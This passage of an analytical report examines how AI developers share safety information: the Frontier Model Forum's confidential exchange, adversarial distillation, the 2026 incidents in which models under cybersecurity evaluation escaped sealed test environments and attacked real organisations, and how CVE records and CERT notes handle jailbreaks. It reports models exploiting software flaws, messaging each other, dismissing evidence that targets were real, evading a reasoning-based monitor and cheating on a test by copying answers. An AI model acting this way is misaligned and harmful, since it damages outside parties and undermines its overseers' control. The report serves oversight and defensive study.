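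These statements are credible, since six companies with large security teams would have little reason to spend a year building such a system and then not use it. But they don't show how many attacks members exchanged, or how many they fixed and how quickly. They would still be true if members had exchanged only a dozen attacks and made two small changes. The Whisper Leak researchers, who had far fewer resources, named four companies that had fixed their services and the month in which each had done so.

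The Forum also said in February that it intended to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement. In testimony in June, Meserole described the agreement as one among the Forum's members and mentioned no outside participants. Neither the Forum's list of news to the end of July nor its November statement about the jailbreak scale says that the trial had begun. It may have started without an announcement, but there is no public evidence that it did.

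Earlier cases show how much the trial could matter. Skeleton Key worked on models from six companies, including Mistral and Cohere, which are not members of the Forum. Four companies fixed Whisper Leak, including xAI and Mistral, which are also outside the Forum. A notice sent only to members would have missed all three companies, even though at least two of them were willing to act when told about a problem.

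### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief, the Forum distinguished three activities that it thought people often confuse. *Information sharing* is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange to prevent future failures, in which every party can give and receive information. *Incident reporting* is a formal notification to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, generally because a law or agreement requires it. *Incident response* is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it, which the affected developer normally leads.

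In the invented case of Alder and Birch, Alder shares information when it writes to Birch about its faulty grader. If a hidden test failure had let a dangerous defect into hospital software, Alder might also have to report the incident to a regulator. Alder's incident response would include withdrawing the model and repairing the grader.

The Forum wants to keep these activities separate because rules that suit one can damage another. If sharing a near miss automatically created a duty to report it, companies would share fewer near misses. A very broad definition of a reportable incident could make serious events hard to find among trivial ones. If developers must report a root cause by a short deadline, they may send an unreliable diagnosis because they haven't found the cause yet.

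Birch's task does not fit neatly under any of the three headings. Birch has had no incident to report or contain, but it still needs to search its reward code and perhaps withdraw a safety claim. The agreement allows this kind of work. The Forum lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all limited to safety and security, including testing models, fixing vulnerabilities, improving safety-related training practices and informing internal safety policies. Under such terms, Birch's sales staff could not use Alder's notice to win customers, which removes one of Alder's reasons for staying silent.

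However, the Forum's public descriptions of the agreement include no requirement that a recipient test its models, reply to the sender or record why it decided that a notice did not apply. The full agreement may contain such requirements. If it does, disclosing them would do the Forum little harm and would give outsiders a much better reason to rely on the arrangement.

### The dispute over confidential exchange

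The Forum argues that the exchange should stay voluntary and private because companies will share candidly only if they do not expect a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss to follow. Some material is also too dangerous to publish, such as a jailbreak that still gets a model to help with a biological weapon. The narrow scope lets the Forum bring together the teams that build the defences and send them useful information without overloading them with less relevant reports. Meserole added in the June testimony that governments should strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, because it is faster to build on trusted relationships.

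Criticism of industry self-regulation grew in September 2026, when The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to create another industry body without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the body would reportedly set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that nobody had specified its enforcement powers. Stan also noted that Bill Gates had called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, had criticised it. Both were speaking about the industry in general, not about the Forum's exchange.

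Their objection does apply to the exchange, though. The companies that send and receive the notices also govern the organisation that reports on how well the exchange works. No outsider can check whether a member ignored a warning, and the public descriptions mention no penalty for doing so. A mandatory system could fix this, but it might also make companies more careful about what they put in writing, as the Forum fears.

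One outside test gives a rough idea of how much members' defences still differed. The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* on 29 July 2026, 16 months after the agreement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that at least one developer already used.

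Google has been a member from the start, so membership had not brought its model up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. This doesn't show that the exchange delivered nothing, because Google may have received useful notices and decided that stronger filters would block too many legitimate requests, or it may have put its effort into newer models. Either way, access to other members' information is not enough to produce a strong defence.

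Confidentiality is easy to justify for working attacks and the details of a company's training, but much harder to justify for annual totals, such as the number of notices that members sent and the number of recipients that tested their models. Those totals would show whether members were using the system, though not whether the notices were important or the tests thorough.

### When rivals were copying their models

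The most detailed public example of members working together concerns adversarial distillation, which threatens their business as well as safety. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often do this legitimately to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It is adversarial when someone copies another company's model without permission, typically by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers.

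The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (23 February 2026) describes several ways to copy another developer's model. A copier can ask the model for its reasoning as well as its answers, submit their own model's reasoning for correction, or have the original model grade other models' work and explain the grades. The Forum's main safety concern is that the copy may acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards that the original developer built around them. Detection is difficult because ordinary customers use many of the same kinds of prompt.

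Meserole's testimony cites accounts of distillation published by Google and OpenAI on 12 February and by Anthropic on the day of the Forum's brief. On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. Bloomberg attributed this to people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration rare. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, instead described it as a plan that the companies had announced, and welcomed it as an example of rivals cooperating because they faced a common opponent. Neither account establishes how much information the companies exchanged or how many attempts they stopped.

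Sharing information can help the companies stop people from copying their models. In a hypothetical case, someone trying to copy the models opens 3,000 accounts with each of three companies and sends 100 questions a day from each account. This yields 900,000 answers a day, yet no single account looks much busier than a keen customer's. One company then notices that its 3,000 accounts all came through the same reseller. If it shares the reseller's name, the other two can search their records and close the matching accounts within hours.

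A developer that warns others about copying of its model is a victim and admits no mistake. It reveals little about its own training, and the recipient can act without deciding whether the two models share a cause. Helping a competitor also helps the sender, because both lose customers if a copier can sell similar abilities more cheaply. A notice about a training error has none of these advantages, and it may leave the recipient with weeks of work and an awkward question about a product it has already released.

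The episode therefore suggests that competitors share information most readily when they face a common outside opponent and lose little by sharing. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a single case, which may not be typical of what members exchange. Companies had good reason to publicise model copying because they wanted help from the US government, but they would want to keep quiet about a jailbreak that still works. Members may share jailbreaks just as readily without outsiders hearing about it.

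The companies had legal doubts even though they had a strong shared interest and an agreement already in place. Two months after Bloomberg's report, Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law, and said guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable.

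## The evaluation incidents of July and August 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, and the search exposed a fault at a supplier that three developers used. Anthropic published three incidents of its own on 30 July. By then Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills for both companies, had told OpenAI about another incident. Meta confirmed a further case in early August.

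All of these models were taking cybersecurity evaluations. Developers run such tests to learn how much damage a model could do if someone misused it, and they switch off some safeguards to measure its full ability. In a typical exercise, known as capture the flag, the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In these incidents, models also attacked real organisations.

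### Who told whom, and when

These are the main notices and disclosures, all in 2026.

| Date | From | To | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI | JFrog, a software supplier | A flaw that OpenAI's models had exploited |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Public | A break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | OpenAI's models as the likely attacker |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Public | The same incident |
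| 27 July | Anthropic | Irregular and affected organisations | Three incidents in Irregular's test environment |
| 29 July | Irregular | OpenAI | A similar incident with OpenAI's models |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Public | The three incidents |
| 3 August | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI | A separate incident in the institute's own tests |
| 4 August | The institute and OpenAI | Public | The institute's incident; OpenAI also disclosed Irregular's |
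| Early August | Meta | Public | An incident in Irregular's test environment |
| 9 September | Anthropic | Public | A fourth incident, from January |

Hugging Face's post of 16 July helped OpenAI even though Hugging Face did not yet know who had attacked it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate odd behaviour in a test, and the day after, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, so the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. A day later OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026).

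Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the date of each step in the company's response. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding records that suggested internet access. By Friday it had identified three incidents, involving six of 141,006 evaluation runs. Four of the six runs involved attacks on the same organisation. On Monday Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations, and it published its account that Thursday.

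*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Irregular told OpenAI about the similar incident on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's own disclosure and one day before Anthropic's. OpenAI's disclosure had therefore led, through a competitor and a shared supplier, to a notice about its own models.

### Different causes

OpenAI's models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, whereas the models at Irregular used a connection that was open by mistake. Fixing one problem would not have fixed the other. In *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, ComplexDiscovery warned readers against treating the summer's disclosures as one failure repeated at several companies.

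ComplexDiscovery also described a case involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Frontier Security, an American testing firm, found that the model had cheated on a test by copying the answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. The testers had allowed access to a short list of sites for software maintenance, including GitHub. The model did not break into anything.

Anthropic called Irregular's open connection both a misconfiguration and the result of a misunderstanding with its testing partner. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* attributes the connection to the misunderstanding. Anthropic also wrote that neither company had known about the connection. Another developer can check for a misconfiguration by trying to connect from inside the test environment, but to find a misunderstanding it has to ask the testing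 firm what each side thinks they agreed.

Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers had invented a company for one scenario without realising that its name matched a real web domain. Models from several developers then attacked the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to this single scenario. But Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one involved the matching name, so a developer that checked only that scenario would have missed the other two. The matching name explains why models from different companies attacked the same site, but they could attack real sites only because the connection was open.

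### Why Anthropic's search worked

Anthropic looked for cases where Claude had been able to reach the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. If Anthropic had searched only for the cause at OpenAI, a model exploiting an unknown software flaw, it would have missed all three incidents.

Anthropic would also have struggled to run the narrower search. OpenAI's first post described the flawed software only as a tool that supplied software packages to the test environment. OpenAI did not name the product, JFrog's Artifactory, until 28 July, after Anthropic had found its own incidents and notified Irregular. OpenAI may have withheld the name to give JFrog time to prepare a fix. Anthropic did not need the name, because it could form a useful question from the public description of the symptom.

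Anthropic's first search addressed a broad question but missed some relevant records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) explains that the company had searched the transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but that belief also needed checking. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found another set in which Claude had internet access. Those transcripts showed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026.

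Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,400 times as many as before. It included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, as well as records from training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

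The quick search was still the right place to start. It gave Anthropic enough evidence to notify Irregular within four days. Waiting for the larger search would have left OpenAI and the affected organisations uninformed for longer. But a fast review can establish that a problem exists without necessarily establishing how often it occurred. Anthropic did warn in July that its account might change.

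### Irregular as the common supplier

Irregular was the source of the shared problem and also the quickest channel for telling others about it. After Anthropic's notice, it disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It knew whose models it had tested, so it could tell OpenAI directly that its models were involved. This took two days. OpenAI did not have to guess whether a general warning applied to it and then search its own records. Irregular's repair also covered every customer that used the evaluation.

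How Meta found out is less clear. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, a Reuters report, quotes Meta's statement attributing the open connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular told Reuters that the problem was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that Meta had "subsequently found" the problem, which might mean that Meta searched its own records or that Irregular told it. Neither Meta nor Irregular has given a date for any notice between them.

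The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported details that Meta had not volunteered. It identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said the model had altered the internal systems of the company it attacked. Meta had not confirmed the alteration or released a full report when ComplexDiscovery reviewed the case in August. Other developers learned from the news reports that Meta had a problem, but gained no new way to look for the cause.

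A supplier's commercial position also affects what it publishes. Irregular held back its account until all the affected customers had commented publicly. This respected their wish to control their disclosures, but companies that were not customers had to rely on partial accounts until then. Irregular also had an interest in presenting the cases as one old problem that it had already fixed. OpenAI's account supports that description because it also mentions a fictional target whose name matched a real domain. The evidence in Meta's case is mainly the two companies' short statements.

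Irregular promised a white paper on how to contain models during such tests, and OpenAI planned to contribute. There is no public sign that the paper had been published by early December.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge across seven models. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting harm.

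Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered AISI's incident together with Irregular's, but a developer needed to respond to the two differently. Everyone at AISI already knew that the test environment was connected to the internet, so the useful question there was what the models might do with the connection, rather than whether it existed. AISI had not told the models to avoid using it against outsiders, and it admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved.

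AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, and published the next day. The public accounts do not give the date it told Anthropic. AISI spent those six days reviewing all the runs. The delay did not prolong the incident, because AISI had already stopped the tests. But a preliminary message on 28 or 29 July could have led both developers to check whether other testers were running their models under similar conditions.

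An earlier notice from Anthropic to AISI might have been more valuable. The unauthorised behaviour at AISI began on 25 July, one day after Anthropic had identified an incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real company. Anthropic had already stopped its own cybersecurity evaluations, while AISI was giving the same model open internet access. Neither organisation mentions in its account a warning from Anthropic before AISI noticed the problem itself. Anthropic may not have known about the test, or it may have warned AISI without saying so publicly. If it sent no warning, it overlooked an outside tester that could have used one immediately.

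### The Frontier Model Forum and other developers

There is no public record of the Frontier Model Forum taking part in these exchanges, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are members. Its publication list had nothing on the incidents as of 10 September. Members may have discussed them privately under their confidential agreement, but Anthropic attributed its review to OpenAI's public disclosure, and OpenAI attributed its later notices to Irregular and AISI. A notice through the Forum would not have reached xAI or Moonshot, which are not members.

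Anthropic encouraged other AI companies to carry out similar reviews. ComplexDiscovery's survey of the disclosures lists none from Google or xAI, and neither company appears to have publicly reported the results of a review. They may have searched and found nothing, or not searched. Irregular said it waited for all the relevant customers, which suggests that no other customer was affected by the scenario with the matching name. This does not establish whether models escaped from tests run by other firms or by developers themselves.

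A short statement that a company had searched and found no incidents would have helped other developers judge whether the problem was widespread, even without details of the company's tests. The statement would also have given customers a reason to ask what the company had searched, which may be why companies avoid such statements.

### The months before anyone looked

The response in late July was fast, but some of the incidents had gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first account dated the earliest incident to April, but the company later found a fourth from January, about seven months after it happened. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had detected the attacks.

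The incidents were rare and hard to spot. Irregular put them at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and said they usually occurred after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first search found about one affected run in 23,500, so a spot check of a few hundred runs would almost certainly have missed them. Existing monitoring tools also flag much of a model's legitimate activity in these tests, because its task is to carry out simulated attacks.

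Anthropic also had a gap in its monitoring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes months of work to tighten security and extend monitoring of its models. That work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally used automated tools to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

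Once Anthropic had a reason to look, it found the first three incidents in about a day. It had the records all along, and checking whether a supposedly sealed machine can reach the internet is a basic precaution. Anthropic seems to have missed the incidents more because it had no reason to look than because the search was difficult. OpenAI's disclosure was therefore valuable even though the technical cause of OpenAI's incident did not apply to Anthropic.

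OpenAI had earlier warning signs but did not notify other AI developers about them. Its technical report describes models leaving messages for one another in May and gaining unauthorised internet access by 26 May. Around then, an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which models were misusing the same software, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI discovered that models had gained administrator access to the software. It applied fixes, told JFrog about the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, models began reaching the internet again through a different flaw.

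OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. If it had warned other developers in late May, Anthropic could have begun its review eight weeks sooner. But the information had not reached the right people inside OpenAI. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the messages between models in early July. An agreement between companies cannot help much if the staff who notice a problem do not realise it is worth passing on.

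It is also hard to know how readily OpenAI would have published if no outsider had been affected. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of willingness to come forward, because the organisations involved had noticed nothing, but the publicity around OpenAI's incident had already made the subject harder to avoid.

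### What the outside reviews covered

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to study its models' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concentrating on the period from 7 to 13 July. According to the version published by Redwood Research, the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside the scope. The report therefore offers no independent judgement on whether OpenAI should have acted on the signs in May and June.

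Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. METR's researchers could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff were allowed to share confidential information with them.

METR's October review of Anthropic was separate and relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their review as relatively lightweight. It cannot independently confirm what happened at Irregular or how thoroughly Anthropic searched.

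### Rechecking the models as well as the connections

The accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI also point to a possible shared cause in the tasks. OpenAI traced the first messages between its models to tasks that depended on files the models could not reach. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude began looking for targets on the internet after failing to reach the simulated one. At AISI, mistakes in some prompts led models to believe that no permitted solution existed. An impossible task may lead a persistent model to look for a way around the rules, whichever company trained it. AISI cautioned that this could not be the full explanation, because models also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

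Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm that each task can be solved. It also asked them to block internet access by default, verify the block before every evaluation, tell the model explicitly what it may attack and monitor each run as it happens. AISI adopted similar measures. Outside testers often work for several developers, so precautions that one company requires may also protect the others. OpenAI said on 4 August that it would review its arrangements with testers, including how they notify it of incidents, and would convene other developers and evaluators to discuss shared practices.

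Anthropic went further and tested its models in simulations based partly on AISI's and OpenAI's incidents, and thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. As it described on 31 August, it first deliberately trained one model on 80 real training environments that were vulnerable to cheating. That model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the idea that rewarding cheating during training can contribute to this kind of failure, though Anthropic did not claim this was the only cause.

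This work also changed Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents. In July, it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5 had dismissed considerable evidence that its targets were real. When researchers edited the record to make this evidence clearer, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

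In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, although Anthropic was unsure how well the simulation predicted real behaviour. Anthropic also tested its monitors on the original transcripts. New monitors that blocked actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. Other new monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning.

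Anthropic concluded that its pre-release testing had failed to reveal misalignment this severe, and added tests for it. A developer acting on the July account would have checked its network connections, but would have had little reason to recheck its models until the September account came out six weeks later.

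## Adapting CVE records and CERT notices to AI models

In July and August 2026, AI developers had to judge from blog posts and news reports whether another company's failure might also happen to them. Software companies can often check CVE records to see whether a vulnerability affects them, because many companies run the same code, whereas competing AI developers mostly train their own models.

### How a CVE record is made

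Only organisations authorised by the CVE programme can assign identifiers. They include software suppliers, open-source projects, security researchers and national response teams. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, each assigner has a defined scope, which for a supplier usually means its own products. The assigner with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to issue an identifier. If the vulnerability is already public and that assigner declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must judge the case. If that body determines that there is a vulnerability, it must direct another assigner to act, so a supplier can't keep a public vulnerability off the list by ignoring the request.

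An assigner can reserve a CVE identifier while a finding is still private, but must reject the identifier if nobody makes the vulnerability public. CVE is therefore of little use for a finding that two developers want to keep between themselves.

A CVE record must name at least one product that is affected or might be, give the type or cause of the vulnerability, describe it in prose and link to a public source. It should also list the versions that contain a fix. Each product has a status of "affected", "unaffected" or "unknown". The assigner should replace "unknown" within a reasonable time, but may leave it if nobody has investigated. The CVE Program recommends identifying the cause with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types. Since August, an assigner that cannot yet determine the cause may publish the record without it and add it later.

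The severity score comes from a separate scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which an international body of security response teams maintains. In version 3.1, four of the eight basic measures cover how easy the attack is: whether it works remotely, how complex it is, what access the attacker needs first, and whether a user has to do something. The other four cover whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and how badly the attack harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Together they give a score of up to 10 for a reasonable worst case.

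### How companies use an identifier

CVE-2018-10055 identifies a programming error in TensorFlow. Every product that is vulnerable because it contains the faulty code shares that identifier, and a supplier that updates the library in its own product should cite the identifier. Customers' scanning software can then compare the versions installed on their machines with the affected versions. TensorFlow's developers don't need a list of users, because users can find out for themselves whether they are affected. This is an advantage over a private briefing, which reaches only the companies the sender thought to include.

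An identifier can also create a duty to act. Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules require agencies to patch known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only entries with a CVE identifier. A private briefing creates no such duty unless the recipients have agreed to one.

The notification rules mainly help information travel up the supply chain. An assigner that finds a vulnerability in another supplier's product should try to notify that supplier. It has no similar duty to notify a competitor whose separately built product might have the same weakness. This matters more for AI models than for ordinary software, because a competitor that uses faulty code can find the record, while one that trained its own model has no shared component to search for.

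### An identifier for an algorithm

Spring and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, explored the problem through two thought experiments. In the first, they imagined assigning a CVE identifier to gradient descent, because attackers can make any classifier trained with it misclassify. The precedent was MD5, a cryptographic algorithm that already had a CVE identifier for a weakness inherited by every product using it. Under the rules of the time, one identifier would have covered every system trained with gradient descent.

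Those systems' owners would have learned very little from the identifier. Nobody had a list of which products used which algorithms, and Spring and colleagues expected ordinary scanners not to detect the algorithms. Staff would have had to add the information to their inventories by hand. There was no known line of code to change, so organisations that require staff to fix listed vulnerabilities promptly would have had one that nobody could fix.

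The severity score was no more helpful. In a plausible worst case, an attacker could act remotely and automatically, without logging in or relying on a user's mistake. If the classifier helped steer a car, a wrong answer could cause a crash. These assumptions gave the maximum score of 10.0, even without loss of confidential data. Spring and colleagues thought the score was probably unreasonable and suspected CVSS was at fault. An algorithm has so many possible uses that its worst case is nearly always terrible.

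Under a literal reading of the CVE rules, the weakness seemed to qualify for an identifier, but several CERT/CC analysts preferred to treat it as a category in CWE, partly because nobody owns gradient descent and partly because some trained models are much less exposed to attackers than others. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation. The analysts' preference seems sensible, because a category can warn developers about a type of problem without implying that a particular product is broken and will soon be fixed.

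### An identifier for a trained model

The second thought experiment assigned the identifier to a trained model instead. A model usually has an owner and a version, so the advice can be more specific. For the T-shirt that hid its wearer from two person-detection models, one suggestion was infrared cameras, because clothing that produces a misleading heat pattern is harder to make.

However, it is often unclear whether two versions count as the same model. Developers had rebuilt one of the two person detectors in several programming frameworks, and many versions trained on the same images were available to download. Someone would have had to decide which versions were similar enough to share an identifier, then track the models derived from them. Every known model was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every new release could have started with an open record.

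Spring and colleagues also worried that researchers would see an identifier as a black mark and stop sharing their models. The concern is strongest for academics who give models away and gain little from publishing them. A company that sells access to a model has commercial reasons to release it anyway, but it might resist calling a weakness a vulnerability.

CVE-2019-8760 may already be a record of this kind. It concerned a vulnerability in Face ID, which Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple had not released details of its response when Spring and colleagues wrote, so another maker of face-recognition software could learn that Apple had had a problem, but not what to look for in its own model.

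### Leaving the decision to model providers

*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more practical arrangement. The paper, by five authors from the software company Red Hat, focuses mainly on models that anyone can download. Anyone who finds a security flaw would first report it confidentially to the model's provider. The provider would investigate and, if authorised, assign a CVE identifier. If it refused, the finder could appeal to the CVE programme. The paper proposes a separate process for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities.

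The provider would also publish a VEX statement, a standard notice of whether a product has a known vulnerability. This would partly make up for the missing list, because a provider knows which models it has released, even if it doesn't know who uses them. If several competitors issued such statements about the same attack, outsiders could see who had looked into it and what each had concluded.

A statement that a model is unaffected is harder to interpret than the same statement about software. A software supplier may be able to point out that its product doesn't contain the faulty code, but a model provider would usually have to report a test, whose result depends on the prompts, the number of attempts and the filters in place. A useful statement would need to include those details so that customers could distinguish an attack that failed 10,000 times from one that failed ten times.

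### What the current CVE rules cover

The CVE Program does not let assigners accept or reject a case solely because of the type of technology, and it lists AI and machine learning among its examples. But other rules exclude many of the failures AI developers may share. Behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which probably rules out the accidental grading of chains of thought at Anthropic and OpenAI. Vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available should not receive CVE identifiers. That excludes models still in training and probably private test environments such as Irregular's.

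Jailbreaks are a borderline case. In the August revision, the CVE Program clarified that getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique is not normally a vulnerability. The rule does not mention jailbreaks, but it could apply to the filters that AI companies use to detect and block dangerous requests. It makes exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific faults in a supplier's implementation. A prompt that occasionally gets past a filter might not qualify, while one that gets past it every time might. If an assigner can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier.

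Even if a jailbreak qualifies, its records may not show that it works on several models. Products share an identifier if they share vulnerable code. If they don't, or if nobody is sure, each should get its own. Eight separately trained chatbots could therefore have eight records for the same attack, and a developer that looked up its own product would find only one. As an exception, functionality that nobody can use securely must have a single identifier. This exception was written for products that use another product's functionality. An assigner might argue that it also covers in-context learning, the ability behind many-shot jailbreaking, but few developers would accept that a basic ability of language models cannot be made safe.

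Under one rule that supports wider disclosure, assigners should publish a vulnerability and give it an identifier if people outside the supplier need to act or assess their risk. Taken literally, the rule covers a jailbreak that other developers should try on their own models.

### CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks

CERT/CC also publishes vulnerability notes under its own identifiers, which begin with "VU#". These notes can cover problems outside the scope of CVE, and by January 2025 they included jailbreaks. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), published that month, described an attack on a single model. In a response quoted by SC Media, OpenAI thanked CERT/CC for disclosing the findings and said it was constantly working to make its models more robust.

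Three months later, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211, described jailbreaks that affected much of the industry. Both change how a model interprets the conversation so that it stops applying its safeguards. One worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot, and the other worked on all of these except Meta AI.

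Two outside researchers had each reported one of the attacks. CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025, with the following record of its contact with suppliers.

| Supplier | Notified | Days before publication | Reply recorded |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | 27 March |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
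| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

Microsoft has no entry in the note, although CERT/CC listed its Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks. The entry for Grok names X, the social media company, rather than xAI, the developer. Microsoft and xAI may have received the information in other ways, but the note has no record of this. The public record also gives no reason why Meta and X heard later than the others.

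DeepSeek replied after three weeks. It had concluded that the model had invented the internal parameters and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) in the example rather than leaked them. It therefore considered the attack a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its safeguards. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak and "unknown" for the second. The other six suppliers are "unknown" for both.

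DeepSeek had disputed how serious the problem was and what to call it, but had not denied that the jailbreak worked. CERT/CC listed DeepSeek among the services affected by both attacks in the main text of the same note, so a reader who checked only the status would get the wrong impression.

CERT/CC's machine-readable version is even more misleading. It supports only two statuses, "known affected" and "known not affected", so it omits every supplier marked "unknown" and lists only DeepSeek, as not affected. CERT/CC warns in that version that it is a limited advisory and identifies suppliers rather than specific products. A company that used it to check its AI suppliers automatically would find no affected products, though the notice's prose names eight. The file also contains no CVE identifier.

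It is hard to tell what the suppliers did. CERT/CC wrote that various affected suppliers had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it did not say which, and the note includes only DeepSeek's statement. Others may have replied informally or fixed the problem without replying. There is no public sign that any supplier reviewed a safety claim as a result.

The note established that the two attacks transferred, since nearly identical wording worked on several companies' models. CERT/CC took this as a sign of a systemic weakness but did not identify its cause. Recipients could try the same attacks, but they had no diagnosis to help them find variations.

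Despite its gaps, the note lists which companies CERT/CC notified and on what date, information missing from Anthropic's and Microsoft's accounts of their 2024 briefings. It would be more useful if CERT/CC asked each supplier two questions: whether the attack worked when the supplier tried it, and whether the supplier considers it a vulnerability. DeepSeek might have answered yes to the first and no to the second, which customers would have understood.

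### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

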